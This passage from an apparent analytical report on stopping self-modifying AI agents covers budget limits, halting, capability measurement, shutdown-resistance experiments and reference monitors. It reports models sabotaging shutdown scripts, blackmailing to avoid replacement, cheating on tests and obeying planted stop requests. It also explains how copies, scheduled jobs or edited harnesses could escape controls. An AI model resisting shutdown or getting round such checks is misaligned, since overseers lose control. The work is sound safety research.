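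The token limit probably contributed little to the savings. Runs with a contract used an average of 7% of the 50,000-token limit, with a standard deviation of about 3,200 tokens, so few can have come near it. The cap on rounds and the prompts about the remaining budget are more likely causes, but the experiment changed all three at once.

In a second experiment, three agents worked in sequence to research, analyse and report on 50 topics. Ye and Tan report no violations of the rule that the agents' budgets must fit within the total. That rule covers only the budgets assigned, and one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. The monitor can count a model call's tokens only after the call ends, so it can block the next call but can't interrupt the current one.

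The coding agent's $10,000 limit therefore takes effect only when the call that passes it ends. With 30 calls running at once, each costing up to $20, the bill could exceed the limit by almost $600. The company can avoid this by capping the length of each call and setting aside its maximum cost before it starts.

The other two experiments tested how limits affect agents' work. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with 90 seconds and moderate reasoning effort got 86% right, compared with 70% for agents with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, which ran out of time on 26% of the puzzles. In 24 simulated crises, agents with a quality target and a cap on rounds used 23% fewer tokens to write messages of similar quality. One agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything.

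All four experiments used small Gemini 2.5 models, which are now old. The eight agent frameworks that Ye and Tan surveyed already had timeouts and caps on the number of rounds, so most companies first need to switch them on.

### Systems built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose designing every AI system so that it is guaranteed to reach a final state after a limited number of steps (*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, the journal version of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*). A language model that stops after a fixed number of tokens meets this requirement, but an agent that calls the model in a loop may not, even though every call finishes.

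A counter around the whole loop can restore the guarantee of termination by ending the loop after a fixed number of steps. A counter inside the model can also restore it by eventually forcing every output to a fixed final value. The outside counter is better for a self-modifying system, because the system might edit the inside one.

Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system a reason to stop, through a utility function with a growing penalty for time:

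U(t, s) = R(s) − αe^(βt)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, t is the running time, and α and β set the size and growth of the penalty. If the highest possible reward is 100, α is 1, and β is 0.1 per hour, then after about 46 hours the penalty exceeds any reward the system could earn.

The penalty doesn't guarantee that the system halts. It must stop growing when the system stops, or stopping gains the system nothing. The system must also choose its actions by this function, which we can't assume of a trained language model. The penalty could also make the system's behaviour worse. With these numbers, an hour spent on tests lowers the score by about 0.1 points at the start and 5.7 points after 40 hours, so a system that is running late has a much stronger reason to skip them.

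Melo and colleagues value halting mainly because it makes alignment decidable. If the system always halts and its inputs have a fixed length, a checker can in principle run it on every possible input and have a judge program accept or reject each result. They acknowledge that the check may be impractical and that a system that always halts may still be misaligned. They suggest keeping the number of possible states to around 2^80, far fewer than an ordinary computer's memory allows. A machine that checked a billion billion states a second would still need about two weeks to check them all.

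The paper also describes a less demanding method, in which the judge checks each output as it appears and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. This works for any system that halts, but it needs a formal judge of good behaviour, which the paper describes as the main practical difficulty.

A halting guarantee also doesn't limit what the system does before it halts. The coding agent could send the payroll database to a stranger at step 3 and still stop on schedule at step 1,000. It could reach its limit halfway through moving customer records and leave them in a worse state than if it had finished. Or it could start a copy of itself on its last step, and the copy would continue the work after the original halts. The charter therefore needs rules about what the agent may do during the run and what state it may leave behind.

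### When a capability test runs out of hard tasks

A charter can require self-modification to stop once the system reaches a certain capability, but this works only if someone can measure that capability. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task, in human expert time, that METR predicts an AI agent will complete half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the agent's results on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. On 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

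Suppose a laboratory had adopted a rule in May that self-modification must stop once a model's time horizon reaches 24 hours. METR's tasks could not have reliably shown whether a model had reached that threshold. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a model's limit, METR needs some tasks that the model can solve and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show where its ability ended.

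The analysis matters more when few tasks remain that are hard for the model. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A correction of that size would lower an estimate of 28 hours to about 22, putting the model back under the laboratory's limit.

Requiring higher reliability makes the horizon even harder to measure. METR (2026) estimated in January that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If faulty tasks kept every model's score at 98%, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero, and the laboratory's rule would never take effect.

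The model being tested can also affect the result. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measurement depended heavily on how the testers detected and treated cheating, such as exploiting bugs in the tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Undetected cheating raises the score, so it could trigger a capability threshold too early, or keep a run going when the rule is to stop once improvement ends.

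METR has since added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the 16-hour ceiling applies to the tasks METR was using in May. But any fixed set of tasks has a ceiling, and METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

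A charter can allow for this by setting the threshold well below the ceiling. Horizons had recently been doubling about every four months, so a limit of 8 hours would have left about four months before models reached 16 hours. A system that improves itself faster than the trend would leave less time. The charter should also treat "too high to measure" as having crossed the threshold, because otherwise the rule would not apply to the most capable systems.

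Someone must also decide whether a system has met a termination condition. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release and tested it on five tasks, but said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. An outside evaluation like this doesn't trigger a stop unless the charter makes someone responsible for acting on it.

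### What has to stop

Halting one process may not stop the agent's work. When the coding agent reaches its fiftieth change, a copy may be running in a test environment, a scheduled job may be set to restart the agent at midnight, a helper agent may be halfway through fixing a bug, and another version may be waiting for approval. *The AI Scientist* reports that its system once wrote experiment code that kept relaunching itself, and the number of processes grew until a person intervened.

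*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how copies can defeat limits that look sound for each agent separately. If an agent is allowed to spend 100 units and produces two successors that each inherit the full limit, the successors can spend 200 between them. If the operators withdraw the original agent's permission while one successor is offline, that successor may later present its saved permission and keep operating. If the operators restore an old version of an agent along with its old permission, the agent may get back a budget it has already spent.

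The proposed solution is a single ledger, kept outside the agents, that covers all versions. When an agent splits in two, its successors share what remains of its budget. Withdrawing an agent's permission also withdraws every permission that depends on it. A restored version counts as new, so it gets nothing back. For example, if the company rolls the coding agent back from version 30 to version 11, the agent should still have only 20 changes left. The ledger also retires the old version and activates the new one in a single operation, so a crash can't leave both running with full permissions.

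An offline copy can't receive a stop order, so the system checks the ledger whenever an agent tries to do something that needs permission, such as sending a payment. If the system can't confirm that the permission is current, it blocks the action. This keeps the copy from using the company's money or systems, though the copy can still compute.

Zhu and Wang ran 32 cases through a prototype, each in two ways, and it gave the expected answer all 64 times. They also connected it to an altered editing tool from the Darwin Gödel Machine. This is good evidence that the rules can be built, but they chose the cases themselves, and the prototype doesn't verify who is making a request. Their proofs also assume that every action that needs permission goes through the checkpoint.

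With these additions, clause 5 might read:

5. A program that the agent cannot alter counts changes and spending across all copies, helpers and later versions. Self-modification stops after 50 changes, before any model call that could take spending above $10,000, after three changes that fail the drift test, or after seven days unless an operator renews permission. It also stops if a required measurement is missing or unreliable. Stopping ends every running copy that can modify itself and cancels scheduled self-modification and waiting changes. Restoring an old version does not restore its budget.

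During the day, the last approved version can keep fixing bugs. The clause leaves out "when improvement ends" because the operator can judge that from the accumulated scores at each renewal, and the other limits will end the run anyway. It also has no capability threshold because the company relies mainly on restricting what this agent can access, though a laboratory that lets a system train its own successor would need one.

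## Whether a system will let itself be stopped

A program outside the coding agent can end every running copy, as the revised clause 5 requires, without the agent's cooperation. The agent's attitude to being stopped still matters. It writes code on the company's machines all day, so if it had a reason to avoid being stopped, it could act on it long before anyone gave the order. It also writes the tools and prompts of its next version, and the stop has to work on that version too.

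### The argument from instrumental goals

An agent that has been switched off can't achieve its goal, whatever the goal is. It therefore has a reason to stay on even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. As Stuart Russell put it, in a remark quoted by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the argument in three steps:

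1. For many goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve the goal if it preserves itself.
2. So agents with those goals are likely to pursue self-preservation.
3. So they are likely to avoid shutdown.

Step 1 is hard to dispute, but step 2 doesn't follow from it, because an agent can have several goals. Suppose the coding agent wants both to fix bugs and to do what its operators ask. Once the operators order it to stop, staying on helps with the first goal but conflicts with the second. Whether the agent resists depends on how much weight it gives each goal, which the argument doesn't specify. Thorstad adds that if carrying on would lead to a catastrophe for humanity, many goals would give an agent reason to stop.

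Another objection is that trained models may have no stable goals. A language model's goals depend largely on its prompt, and the same model may fix bugs in one session and write poems in the next. This weakens the case that models have a lasting drive to survive, but a goal that lasts for one session is enough to give a system a reason to avoid being stopped. An agent told to clear the bug queue by morning, for example, could fail to finish if it were stopped at midnight.

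Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to show mathematically that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown. Their agent has learned some reward function that gives perfect behaviour in training. In a new situation, it can either shut down or move to a state that it can keep returning to. For any reward function that favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of those two outcomes produces one that makes shutdown the wrong choice, provided the agent cares enough about the distant future. If both functions are equally likely to come out of training, the chance of shutdown is at most one half, and it falls as the number of states the agent can keep returning to grows.

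The weak point is the assumption that they are equally likely. Thorstad replies that models learn general features of situations, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it never encountered one in training. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It argues that how an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its values is poor evidence of how it will behave under the values it has.

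### What a corrigible agent would do

Some researchers have tried to design an agent that has no reason to resist. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Self-modification makes the last requirement especially hard to meet.

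"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) studies a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, but should not prevent anyone from pressing it or cause them to press it. It should build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise do its normal job. The obvious design gives the agent one utility function, U_N, for normal work and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down once someone has pressed the button.

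Rewarding an agent for shutting down fails unless that reward is carefully balanced against the reward for normal work. Suppose normal work is worth 100 points to the agent, shutting down is worth 60, and there is an even chance that someone will press the shutdown button. The agent expects 80 points. If it can keep people away from the button by giving up 10 points, it gets 90, so it does. If shutting down were worth 150 instead, the agent would have a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm its programmers.

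A technique called utility indifference keeps the balance automatically. When someone presses the button, the agent receives U_S plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

Here a is the agent's earlier action and E is an expected value. The correction makes a press and no press equally valuable in expectation, whatever the agent did earlier, so the agent won't give up any expected value to change the chance of a press.

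The agent also won't give up any value to keep the button working. Suppose it can write one of two helper programs. The first obeys the stop order and leaves normal work worth 99.9. The second is slightly simpler, ignores the order and leaves normal work worth 100. With either helper, the correction makes the pressed case worth the same as normal work, so the agent writes the second, however badly U_S rates a helper that nobody can stop. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a more direct version of this failure, in which an agent finds a slightly better use for the resources that its shutdown button takes up.

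Indifference also makes the agent plan as if nobody will ever press the button, which leads to odd behaviour. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The coin would then always be heads in the cases where the button stays unpressed, so the agent values this plan at 10 and builds the arm.

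Soares and colleagues found the simple fix of adding a penalty for tampering inadequate, because an agent that still gains from tampering has a reason to look for forms of it that the penalty doesn't cover. They concluded that no known design met all their requirements.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends the opposite design, an AI system whose goal is to shut down. If the system works out how to escape human control, it switches itself off instead of doing harm, so the goal works as a tripwire. Soares and colleagues had worried that such a system would manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein considers this problem less serious than they do. The idea is attractive for the coding agent, since the agent would end its run if it got access to its own stopping code. But someone would first have to train a model to hold that goal reliably.

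### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the agent an incentive to accept a veto. In their game, a robot's goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting for her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot waits because it can learn from her decision whether the action is good.

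If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Waiting beats acting at once only if e, the human's chance of being wrong, is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, waiting is worth 10p − 10e and acting is worth 20p − 10, so the robot prefers to wait only if e is less than 1 − p. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot therefore defers only to a human who is less likely to be wrong than it thinks it is.

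A robot that is certain its action is good has a reason to bypass its off switch if there is any chance of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reaches the same conclusion in a different model, where the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human values.

This is a problem for self-improvement. If the coding agent comes to believe that 99% of its fixes are right, it no longer has a reason to wait for an operator who wrongly stops it 5% of the time. The same is true if 99% is an overestimate. Designers can't simply make the agent very unsure of itself, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that unnecessary uncertainty makes it less useful. They also accept that an agent should sometimes ignore the off switch, such as when a toddler riding alone to preschool tries to turn off a self-driving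 car.

The robot may also have other ways to learn what people want, in which case it could disable the switch, learn, and then decide. Soares and colleagues raised a similar problem a year earlier. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be quite uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist when people tried to stop it from drugging them.

An AI may not defer even to a rational human if the two know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the example of an assistant with code for deleting files. The code is written for either an old operating system or a new one, and only the assistant knows which. Only the user knows which system she runs. Both kinds of code and both systems are equally likely. Running old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. Running new code is worth 5 on the new system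 and −5 on the old one, which it crashes. Not running the code is worth 0.

If the assistant always asks, a user with the old system should refuse, since she would lose 1 on average by accepting, and a user with the new one should accept and gain 2. The average payoff is then 1. The assistant does better, averaging 1.75, if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, because the user can then infer from a request that the code is new. If it could always tell her which code it had, asking every time would raise the average to 2. The coding agent's requests should therefore include what the agent knows about a change, so that it loses less by asking.

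### Learning from interruptions

The agents in these models reason about whether to avoid being stopped, but an agent that learns by trial and error could learn to avoid it without such reasoning. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how to prevent this. They describe a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. It often rains, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions reduce the reward the robot gets from going outside, so it may learn to stay indoors.

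In one of their examples, an agent can earn 0.9 a step in a place where nobody interrupts it or 1 a step in a place where people may, and each later reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, the first place is worth 1.8 and the second 2. If people interrupt at least half the time, the second is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that takes the interruptions into account avoids it.

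An agent is safely interruptible, roughly, if it still learns to behave as though nobody will interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong treat each interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. They found that Q-learning, a standard method, already has this property because it rates each action by the best next action available, whatever the agent does next. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the next action the agent took, so interruptions lower its ratings, but a small change fixes this.

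The guarantee in "Safely Interruptible Agents" requires that interruptions sometimes fail to take effect while the agent is learning, so that it keeps exploring, though the chance of failure may shrink towards zero. The paper leaves open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, the kind companies usually use to train language models, can easily gain the same property. The gap is bigger for a self-modifying system. The paper stresses that the mechanism that carries out the interruption is part of the agent and not of its environment, so an agent that can edit its own code might be able to edit that mechanism.

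### Thornley's theorem and his proposal

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that a wide class of agents will try to control their shutdown button. His agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. He assumes that its preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. He also assumes that it prefers higher chances of better outcomes, is indifferent to shifts of probability between outcomes it likes equally, plans by predicting its own later choices, and cares about the results of tampering with the button but not the tampering itself. Such an agent will make a press less likely whenever it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and more likely whenever it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

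Thorstad disputes the last assumption with the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but, once told to drop it, prefers to obey. A request can change an AI agent's preferences too, because it is evidence that carrying on could be harmful, and because an agent that respects its operators would prefer not to ignore them. Thornley replies that training an agent to dislike tampering with the shutdown button would be hard. Thorstad counters that only an agent that already cared very little about what people want would need this training.

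Thornley's own solution is to give the agent preferences only between outcomes of the same length. It would prefer fixing ten bugs in an hour to fixing five, but would have no preference between running for one hour and running for two. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained small agents to behave this way in grid worlds, where they collect coins and can press a button to lengthen the game. They scored neutrality as

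−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

where P(l) is the probability that the game lasts l steps. An agent that chooses evenly between two lengths scores 1, and one that chooses the longer game nine times in ten scores about 0.47. The trained agents were close to the best possible score on this measure and on coins collected for a given length.

The second measure doesn't show how many coins a neutral agent gives up. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 100, an ordinary agent takes the long game and gets 100, while a neutral agent averages 50.5. Thorstad argues that this is a large loss, since working for longer is often the right thing to do. It may be acceptable for the coding agent, because the operators can decide how long it runs. However, grid worlds are very different from language models, and a neutral agent has little reason to save its work in case of a crash that would end its run early.

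### The experiments on shutdown resistance

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, whose results Thorstad reviews, asked thirteen models to solve maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

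An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when it was told that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, and to 2% when it was told that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction. These rates are for a past generation of models, from 2025.

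Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, suspected that the instructions hadn't made clear to the models which one took priority. At Google DeepMind, they built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 episodes of each version.

| Version of the test | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
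| Told that shutdown comes before the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| Also told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Only immediate compliance counted toward the 7%, so the other 93% of runs weren't necessarily sabotage. Even an attempt to hand in its answers early counted as a failure. In a third of the failures in the first version, and 89% of the much rarer failures in the second, the model wondered whether getting past the shutdown was the real challenge. The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, in 500 episodes each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere, and some resistance remained when they tried Palisade's clarified instructions.

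Critics in the discussion of the researchers' post replied that the argument from instrumental goals predicts that a model will resist shutdown to finish a task, whether or not it wants to survive for its own sake. One of the researchers answered that if people can set a model's goal in each session, they can also tell it to put shutdown first. The critics think such instructions fix one behaviour at a time, and that operators won't think of every case.

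Ambiguous instructions can't explain all resistance to being stopped. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, most models used blackmail to prevent their replacement even though nobody had given them a goal and the replacement had the same goals. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of this came from a wish to survive and how much from bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda have the better explanation of the maths test, which is that the agent disabled the stop out of confusion. But this is little comfort to a company, since instructions in ordinary work are rarely as clear as the final version of the instructions Rajamanoharan and Nanda used.

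### Tests on models from 2026

In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues published *ShutdownMod*, a much broader test. They took recorded agent sessions, inserted a shutdown request at one of ten points, and asked seven models to respond. The sessions came from SWE-bench Verified; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, which contains developers' real conversations with coding assistants. With 50 sessions from each source and six kinds of request, this made 63,000 trials. The models could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check the request's digital signature to confirm that it came from the trusted operator.

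Models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The researchers also ran the first two without the signature check and planted fake stop requests in files and query results that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results.

| Model | Failed to stop, with check | Failed to stop, no check | Obeyed a planted request |
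|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a check on stop requests, a model that readily stops for its operator often stops for anyone who can give it text. Fable 5 was cautious about planted requests but also refused many real ones. Signing requests avoids much of this problem. The comparison isn't exact, because the runs without a check had only one request per task and prompt, and didn't remind the model that it could verify the request.

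Some models verified the signature on a stop request and kept working. On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had successfully verified the signature. Kimi K3 verified one request but postponed stopping, explaining that it had finished a fix but not submitted it. It treated a token-budget warning containing an instruction to stop as a reason to hurry. The failure counts somewhat overstate defiance, because in 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

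These rates are far below Palisade's, but the tests are too different to show how much models have improved. Even a low rate can make a failure likely across many agents. If a company told 100 agents to stop and each independently had a 1.4% chance of carrying on, the chance that at least one would do so would be 76%.

### When the system can edit its stopping code

ShutdownMod tests whether a model agrees to stop. The models replied to recorded histories and could not change the controller that handled the request. Palisade's test is closer to the situation of a self-modifying system because the models could interfere with the shutdown mechanism, and o3 often did so to finish a set of maths problems. A system with write access to its stopping code may therefore alter it for ordinary reasons.

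Neither test covers an edit made when nobody has asked for a stop. Thorstad's best reply to Thornley depends on a request, which warns the agent that something may be wrong. The coding agent has no such warning when it tidies its harness overnight. It may remove a check for stop orders because the check slows every step, much as the agent in *Corrigibility* writes the simpler helper. The next day it could agree to stop, apparently sincerely, while a scheduled job that it rewrote overnight kept running.

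A self-modifying agent can edit the instructions that worked so well for Rajamanoharan and Nanda as easily as it can edit a charter kept in its prompts. Clause 2 doesn't mention those instructions or the code that carries out a stop. Both belong in the protected core, along with the key the agent uses to check who sent a request.

The gate can also test stopping directly by starting each new version in a sandbox, giving it work, sending a signed stop order at a random moment, and checking from outside that every process has ended. To test whether the agent's edits preserve the stop check, the company can ask it to improve a dummy copy of the harness in which the quickest solution removes the check. A version could stop correctly in a hundred tests and still have a failure rate of about 3%, so the program that ends the processes shouldn't depend on the agent's response.

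## Keeping the enforcing parts outside the system's reach

A program that ends the coding agent's processes is independent of the agent only if the agent can't edit that program. The same is true of the gate, the evaluator, the log and the spending counter. Clause 2 is meant to protect most of these, but something outside the agent has to enforce it.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its existing defences mostly kept outsiders away from the machine. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) instead assumed that the attacker had a legitimate account and could run any program. That assumption fits the coding agent, which needs an account to do its job and writes new programs every day.

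The study recommended building systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what it may do. The mechanism that carries out these checks has to meet three requirements:

1. Nobody it controls can tamper with it.
2. The system invokes it every time.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

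If a user can alter the enforcement mechanism, its decisions can't be relied on. Any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security system, so it also has to be tamper-proof and small. Nobody has grounds for certifying the system unless someone can show that the mechanism works in every case.

Anderson's example of failure was a Honeywell computer whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. To read or write data, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that restriction switched off. The operating system was unsuitable as the monitor because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to check completely, and testers had already broken into it.

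Anderson was also sceptical of such testers. They can find flaws, but their failure to break in doesn't show that a system is secure, because another team might succeed. The coding agent's company should interpret its own tests the same way. A short list of everything that can reach the evaluator is stronger evidence that the evaluator is protected than a hundred failed attempts to reach it.

### Applying it to clauses 2 and 3

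Anderson set out permissions in a table, with users and programs down the side and the things they might use along the top. For the coding agent at night, the table might look like this:

| | Proposed change | Running harness | Evaluator | Log | Spending counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Write | Read | No access | Add entries | Read |
| Gate | Read | Replace | Run | Add entries | Read |
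| Operators | Read | Replace | Change | Read | Change the limit |

The first row turns clause 2 into permissions that an operating system can enforce. The agent writes its new prompts and tools to a separate folder, and only the gate can copy them into the running harness.

It is harder to ensure that the system invokes the gate every time, because there may be other routes into the harness. Suppose the agent edits the company's codebase as part of its work, and a build job copies files from that codebase onto the agent's machine each morning. The agent can't write to the harness directly, but it can change a file that the build job then installs there. Security researchers call the build job a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Surapani and colleagues recommend checking each tool call when it happens, including whose authority it uses,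 instead of trusting a broad credential that the agent received at the start.

The size requirement rules out the evaluator as a reference monitor. With its tasks, test data and packages, it is far too large to check completely. A language model that reviews changes is worse, since nobody can read its weights. The company can get around this by splitting the gate in two. A short program controls who may write where and installs changes, while the evaluator and the reviewers only supply verdicts. The short program can guarantee that the agent did not forge a verdict, though the verdict may still be wrong. Clause 3 might then read:

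3. Only the operators, or an installer that the agent cannot alter, may change the running agent. The installer accepts a change only if it is identical to the version that the evaluator and the reviewers examined. It refuses the change if any required result is missing.

### Ouroboros and its constitution

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed agent with much of this structure. The agent, also called Ouroboros, is open-source software that runs on commercial language models and edits its own tools, prompts and core code. Each accepted edit becomes part of the version that does the next job. Some edits respond to faults found during ordinary work. Others come from tasks meant only for self-improvement. Finishing one of these tasks can schedule the next, so the process has no natural end.

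The agent's charter is a "constitution" of numbered principles, and the agent may not delete or demote the first five. They tell it to:

- act on its own initiative, but never use that freedom to avoid review or override an operator's shutdown, rollback or replacement;
- maintain an unbroken memory of its history;
- fix whole classes of error instead of single cases;
- submit changes to itself to review by several models;
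- rewrite itself within these limits.

Under another rule, no code, prompt or argument from the constitution may delay an emergency stop. This is a sensible rule, because a model that has read about its unbroken history could easily treat that history as a reason to stay on.

The software rereads the constitution from disk on every pass through the agent's task loop and keeps it in the model's input in full. When the agent proposes an edit to its own code, the edit goes through four steps:

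1. Fixed checks examine its version number, its size and whether it respects the limits on data.
2. The software takes a fingerprint of the edit, a short code that would almost certainly differ if a single character changed.
3. Several models review the edit against the constitution. If too few of them respond, the software can't record a clean pass.
4. The software takes the fingerprint again and abandons the edit if the two codes differ.

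Without the last step, the agent could win approval for a harmless edit and then add a line to it.

Two controls, the spending cap and the emergency stop, don't depend on the reviewers. The cap sits outside the agent, which can't raise it with its ordinary tools. The emergency stop goes over a separate, authenticated channel to a supervisor program, which ends all the agent's processes before the agent handles the message. The agent therefore can't weigh the order against its task the way the models in the shutdown experiments did.

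One instance, called Hope, had been running for 161 days by 6 August 2026. It had exchanged messages with about 3,600 people over seven channels, including voice and email, and had spent about $110,600 on models. People could suggest changes, but Hope decided which to pursue. When users noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, it traced the fault and added a check for duplicates. The records show 1,085 self-modification commits (saved changes), nearly seven a day, and the agent wrote 94.2% of them.

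Razzhigaev and colleagues report that no recorded episode resisted operator shutdown. This is encouraging but weak evidence of the agent's inclinations. They don't give the number of shutdowns, and if there were ten, a true resistance rate as high as 26% would still be compatible with the record at the usual 95% level. An agent also has little chance to resist a stop that takes effect before it reads the order. It would have to interfere with the supervisor beforehand, so a record of attempts to do that would be better evidence.

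One incident shows how an agent could resist without intending to. After something deleted nearly all of the agent's unsaved work, a rescue mechanism from an earlier version started up before a reset by an operator. Razzhigaev and colleagues conclude that an agent may develop ways to preserve its work, but that its supervisor must keep the power to halt and replace it.

The reported figures also leave some doubt about how often review blocks a change. The deployment had 1,522 reviewed attempts at self-editing. If each approved attempt produced one commit and there were no other commits, the reviewers blocked about 29% of attempts, but the recent block rate is 63.5%. The reviewers may have become stricter, the proposals may have got worse, or some commits may have bypassed the reviews in this count. The constitution does exempt operations that restore an earlier reviewed version from review.

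The supervisor comes closer to Anderson's requirements than the review panel does. The review code is in the repository that the agent edits. The owner can choose from three settings: the strictest blocks all edits to the repository, the middle one protects the files that govern the agent, and the loosest lets the agent edit even those files if the reviewers approve. The loosest setting therefore relies on the reviewing models' judgement to protect the review process itself.

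Those models may also share the agent's blind spots, as Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge. If three reviewers each miss 10% of bad edits and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same edit 0.1% of the time. If they all miss the same edits, the rate stays at 10%. Another reviewer checks each edit against the whole repository, which could catch a change that looks harmless alone, but one of the owner's other settings skips this step to save context.

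The paper also reports weak isolation in some older benchmark runs, where the agent inherited the operator's home directory and could leave files on the real desktop. The developers corrected this, but say that complete isolation needs a stronger sandbox than rules about file paths. Protection against "ordinary" tools is similarly weak, because the agent can write new ones. The company should put the restriction on the file or the account, so that it applies to any tool the agent writes.

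This evidence comes from the developers' own account of a single lineage, with reflections and records supplied by the agent. It shows that an agent can modify itself a thousand times while an outside stop remains in place. It is weaker evidence that the reviewers kept out harmful changes, since nobody outside the project appears to have checked the approved changes.

### An agent that proposes rules and a gate that keeps them

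*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures what an outside gate rejects. The agent it tests can write new instructions for itself but can't edit the evaluator, the gate, the stored test cases or the record of accepted rules.

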